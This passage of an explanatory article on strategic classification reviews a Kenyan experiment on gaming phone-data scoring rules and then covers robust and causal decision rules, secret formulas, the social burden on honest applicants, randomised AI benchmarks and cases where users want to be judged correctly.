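In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them according to one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their responses gave an estimate of $c_k$ for each behaviour. The last column below is calculated from those estimates.

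| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c_k$, in cents | Extra actions a week if each earns half a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 14 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 9 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.5 |

Complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts sent varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

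In the final stage, the app offered rewards for appearing to be a certain type of person. One message promised up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner. Each offer used either a standard decision rule or a "robust" one that accounted for gaming. Some participants knew only what the app was predicting, while others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out their reward.

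The standard income rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

The researchers compared each payment with the amount the person should have received based on their actual characteristics. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in dollars.

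| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, formula secret | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Income, formula published | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| All characteristics, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| All characteristics, formula published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Across all characteristics, publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead would result in an error 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule when kept secret. The 2020 version of the study by Björkegren and colleagues put this second figure at about 8%. The increase is about 11% relative to the robust rule's own error when kept secret.

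When the rules were published, the robust rule's advantage was statistically significant across all characteristics but not for income alone. The cost model correctly predicted that the robust rules would have lower error once published, but it overestimated how much error gaming would add to the standard ones. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the robust rules, close to the actual $4.13, and $7.78 for the standard rules, far above the actual $4.64.

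Even without gaming, phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so for these two characteristics, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as using a rule that nobody gamed. The experiment is good evidence that planning for gaming reduces the damage, but it doesn't establish that a lender should use such data at all.

### What it takes to measure the costs

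The robust method requires a large effort at the start instead of repeated retraining. In Kenya, enrolling participants and measuring costs took 19 weeks. The greater accuracy also came with lower payouts for participants, who received an average of $3.54 under published robust rules, compared with $3.96 under the standard ones.

Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people, including researchers and online workers, about how Kenyans would respond to rewards. Their guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. According to the study's 2026 online appendix, using the guesses would still cut the predicted error of a published income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using measured costs. For the intelligence rule, the guesses made no useful difference.

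Ordinary retraining did less well in simulations based on the Kenyan data. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining. A developer could not have told from the training data that the fourth round was the right place to stop.

Costs can also change after the developer measures them. If texts became free or an app sent them automatically, a rule based on the old costs would give texts too much weight. The developer would then have to measure the costs again, though less often than a company that retrains every month.

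### Using features that cause the outcome

A developer can also accept that people will respond to a rule and try to design it so that their response is beneficial. For example, if a lender rewards something that makes people better able to repay, their effort to qualify also makes them better borrowers.

It is hard to know which behaviors a rule should reward to encourage improvement. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, although it sounds as if it would. They prove that any general procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a causal inference problem.

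Designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes, so a developer may need experiments or outside knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find such a rule, or report correctly that none exists. A researcher could give it a case in which people can change only one feature, such as their income. The procedure would find a rule if income affects repayment, and report that none exists otherwise. By repeating this with other features, the researcher could map out what causes what.

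Causal features also make retraining safer. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) compares how the two kinds of feature affect the data. When a feature merely correlates with the outcome, gaming changes what a given value predicts, so old data become misleading. When a feature causes the outcome and is unrelated to hidden causes, people who move to a new value have the same prospects as those who were already there. Only the number of people at each value changes, so what the developer learned about each value remains true.

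The developer may still have little data on feature values that few people had before. Horowitz and Rosenfeld propose a training method that encourages people to move toward those values, so that the next round of data covers them. They tested it with simulated responses and assumed that the developer already knew which features were causal. They also point out that the most accurate rule may not be the one that improves people most.

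### When a causal rule can be perfectly accurate

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that a rule based only on causal features can, under certain conditions, make no errors once people have responded to it. In their lending example, income directly affects repayment, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on family background.

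To illustrate the theorem, suppose a borrower repays if their income score plus a hidden factor is at least 50, and the hidden factor ranges from −10 to 10. Anyone with an income score of 60 or more will repay, and anyone below 40 will not. Between 40 and 60, the outcome depends on the hidden factor, which the lender can't see.

The lender approves applicants with an income score of at least 60. If everyone is willing to make an effort worth up to 20 points, all the uncertain applicants raise their scores to 60 and then repay. Anyone the lender still rejects started below 40 and would have defaulted. The rule stays accurate if people become willing to make more effort, because anyone who reaches 60 by real improvement will repay. If the lender also counted education, some applicants might put their effort into a qualification that didn't improve their ability to repay.

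The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden factor together determine the outcome, with no further element of chance.
- Changing a causal feature in the right direction never makes the outcome worse, whatever the hidden factor is.
- A limited amount of improvement is enough to guarantee a good outcome for everyone in the uncertain region.
- The cost of changing features depends on the distance moved, and people are willing to pay enough to leave the uncertain region.

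Real lending could easily violate the third assumption, since an illness or a recession can make even a well-paid borrower default. The fourth assumption matters just as much, because if applicants in the example would put in only 10 points of effort, those between 40 and 50 would stay where they were, and the lender would reject some who would have repaid.

When the conditions fail, using only causal features involves a trade-off. Góis and colleagues divide the remaining error into a part caused by changes in the data and a part caused by ignoring informative features. A causal rule does best when people's responses would make the other features very misleading. If people barely respond, the lender loses useful information by ignoring those features.

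### When borrowers gain in the long run

Góis and colleagues also argue that users can be better off with a lender that anticipates their responses, if the later consequences of gaming are counted. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to a borrower, and a later default costs them 8. Under an ordinary rule, the borrower can fake a feature for 1, get the loan and default, for a net gain of 1. Under a causal rule, they have to spend 5 on real improvement, but they then repay the loan and come out 5 ahead.

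The causal rule leaves a short-sighted borrower better off, even though gaming would also have brought a net gain. Góis and colleagues find that this can happen when the short-term gain from gaming exceeds the long-term loss, as it does here. The borrower still thinks the causal rule is worse, because they look only at the immediate gain, which is 5 under that rule and 9 under the other.

Not every borrower benefits. A borrower who would have to spend 12 on improvement won't do it, and loses the 1 they would have gained by gaming. Someone who would have repaid all along may have to spend 5 to prove it. Góis and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, so it is unknown how many real borrowers would gain.

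### Keeping the rule secret

A developer who can't measure how hard faking is or identify causes can try to hide the rule. In Kenya this worked well in the short term. Among participants who didn't know the formula, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw it. Many of the estimates were imprecise, but the payment errors support the same conclusion, since the standard rules did nearly as well when kept secret as they had on ungamed data.

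But the experiment tested secrecy under favourable conditions. Each offer lasted less than a week, and participants who had seen a formula never later faced a secret offer for the same characteristic. Real applicants can keep trying, share what they learn or pay someone who knows the formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied an African digital lender for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The lender's data may have looked normal until that day. Colombia's secret second poverty formula didn't prevent manipulation either.

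Keeping part of the decision rule secret can reduce gaming if people dislike risk, because they are less willing to make a change that may not help them. If they care only about the average result, uncertainty doesn't reduce gaming unless it also changes what they expect the rule to reward. Either way, honest applicants can't tell what to improve, so secrecy conflicts with telling rejected people how to qualify. It also conflicts with the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

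### Randomised tests for AI developers

AI developers can also respond strategically to a rule. They compete on public benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, and train their models to do well on them. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an outside evaluator could encourage developers to train for everything that matters to users, including abilities the evaluator hasn't thought to test.

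Truong and colleagues assume that training for a test improves the ability it measures, so developers don't fake their gains, but they may neglect abilities that aren't tested. If users care equally about coding and medical advice, but the evaluator publishes a set of tests that covers only coding, a developer trying to maximise its score has no reason to work on medical advice. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best result for users if it leaves out some tasks that matter.

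Suppose the evaluator keeps its tests private and draws one at random after the developer submits a model. A developer who thinks a medical test is as likely as a coding test will train for both. The evaluator then gets better medical advice even though it can't measure the quality of that advice, because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can measure.

More generally, let $\mu$ be how much each task matters to users, as a share of the total, and let $\tilde{\pi}$ be the developer's belief about which task will come up. Users then lose at most

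$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi})$$

compared with the best possible model. $B$ is the largest difference in score between any two models on a single task. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ give to any group of tasks. If the developer expects tests to match users' needs, the distance is zero and nothing is lost. If the developer guesses that the evaluator has only coding tests, privacy achieves nothing.

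### How leaks undo randomisation

A leaderboard that scored models on a single random task would be too noisy to be of much use to anyone choosing a model. Using $k$ tasks reduces the variance of the score to roughly $1/k$ of its single-task value, but it also shows the developer $k$ tasks each round. After enough rounds without a medical question, a developer will conclude that medical tests are unlikely and stop preparing for them.

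Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about users' needs and there are $N$ possible tasks, the loss after $t$ rounds is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}.$$

With 400 possible tasks, the limit after 50 rounds is 11% of its maximum at one task per round and 50% at eight. These are worst-case limits, so actual losses may be much smaller.

The remedy is to keep changing what the tests cover. Drawing new questions from the same pool isn't enough, because the developer is learning which subjects the pool contains. The evaluator has to find gaps, through user reports of failures or audits of which languages and skills the tests omit, and add tests to fill them. An evaluator that fills gaps quickly can use more tasks per round, because what developers learn soon goes out of date.

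Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. They used the results of 48 AI systems to estimate eight underlying skills, and gave the evaluator tests for only four of them. Without correction, the loss to users kept growing over 200 rounds, and grew faster when each round revealed more tasks, whereas with correction it rose at first and then fell. The simulated developers followed a formula, so the results support the model's logic but don't establish how real companies would react.

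Finding new tests may not be the hardest part, since researchers published hundreds of benchmarks each year while HELM, a well-known collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 in five years. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work. The approach depends on the developer's beliefs, which are hard for anyone else to observe.

### The burden on honest users

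Accuracy alone hides what a robust rule costs the people it judges. In the United States, creditworthy people open extra credit lines just to improve their scores, according to Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define the social burden of a rule $f$ as the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted:

$$B_{+}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y=1\Big].$$

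Here $x$ is what the person would honestly show, $x'$ is what they could show instead, $c(x,x')$ is the cost of the change, and $y=1$ means they are qualified. The measure counts this cost even for people who decide not to make the change and are rejected.

Milli and colleagues prove that making a decision rule more accurate under gaming than the best rule that ignores it must increase the social burden. They assume that looking more likely to be qualified takes more effort, while looking less likely takes none. Under this assumption, any rule works like a cut-off on the probability of being qualified. Greater accuracy requires a higher cut-off, which can't make acceptance easier for anyone.

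The earlier loan example shows the trade-off. Applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 50, a loan is worth 10, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The first two columns of results assume that inflating a score costs 1 per point, and the last two are for a disadvantaged group that pays 2 per point.

| Cut-off | Bad loans per 1,000 applicants, cost 1 | Social burden, cost 1 | Social burden, cost 2 | Qualified people rejected per 1,000, cost 2 |
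|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50 |

Raising the cut-off from 50 to 55 prevents half the bad loans to the first group and imposes a quarter of the burden that a cut-off of 60 would. Milli and colleagues recommend considering such intermediate rules because the most accurate rule also imposes the highest burden of any rule worth considering. The best choice of cut-off depends on how harmful a wrong acceptance is compared with the burden on honest people.

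The gap between the two groups also widens as the cut-off rises. At 60, the second group faces twice the burden, and a tenth of its qualified members lose their loans because inflating their scores would cost more than a loan is worth. Milli and colleagues prove that robust rules can burden disadvantaged groups more in this way, and illustrate this with FICO credit score data.

Their theorem treats people's true quality as fixed, so effort can only demonstrate the quality they already have. Góis and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because effort in their model can turn a defaulter into someone who repays. A lender that wants to justify a demanding rule therefore has to know whether meeting it causes applicants to repay more often. The cost assumption behind the burden theorem is also hard to check. Miller and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on the social burden paper,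 later proved that constructing a suitable cost function also requires causal knowledge.

### When users want to be judged correctly

All these designs are meant to limit a conflict between users and developers, but sometimes that conflict is small. Most work on strategic classification assumes that everyone wants a positive decision. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) drop this assumption and highlight the case where users want the system to classify them correctly. In that case, people who change their features make the system's task easier.

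For example, suppose a job site uses a score calculated from people's profiles to sort them into engineers and designers, who are equally common. Engineers' scores average 1 and designers' average −1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The site treats anyone above 0 as an engineer. If nobody changes their profile to influence the score, the site misclassifies 15.9% of people.

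Everyone can now rewrite their profile to move their score by up to 1 point. The result depends on what they want:

| What people want | Cut-off | People misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 0 | 15.9% |
| Everyone wants to be listed as an engineer | 0 | 26.1% |
| Everyone wants to be listed as an engineer | 1 | 15.9% |
| Everyone wants to be listed correctly | 0 | 2.3% |

When everyone wants the same label, moving the cut-off can at best restore the site's original performance. Errors fall by more than four fifths when people instead want to be listed correctly, as when an engineer with a vague profile adds the missing details. Only people the site would otherwise misjudge need to make any effort.

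Retraining is also harmless in this second case. The new data separate engineers from designers more clearly, and 0 is still the best cut-off for that data. It is also the best cut-off when the developer accounts for how people will respond to it, so the stable point and the commitment optimum coincide. A developer who made profiles harder to edit, to prevent gaming, would be blocking the changes that make the site more accurate.

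This depends on users knowing the truth about themselves. If some people in the example were mistaken about which job suited them, they would edit their profiles in the wrong direction. Adaptation would still reduce errors overall as long as fewer than about 28% of people were mistaken.

The developer also has to know what people want from each decision, because the same person may want accuracy in one case and a favourable answer in another. A patient who wants the right treatment has good reason to describe their symptoms carefully, but one who wants a sick note may exaggerate them. Similarly, a chatbot user may want correct code but a flattering opinion of their business plan.
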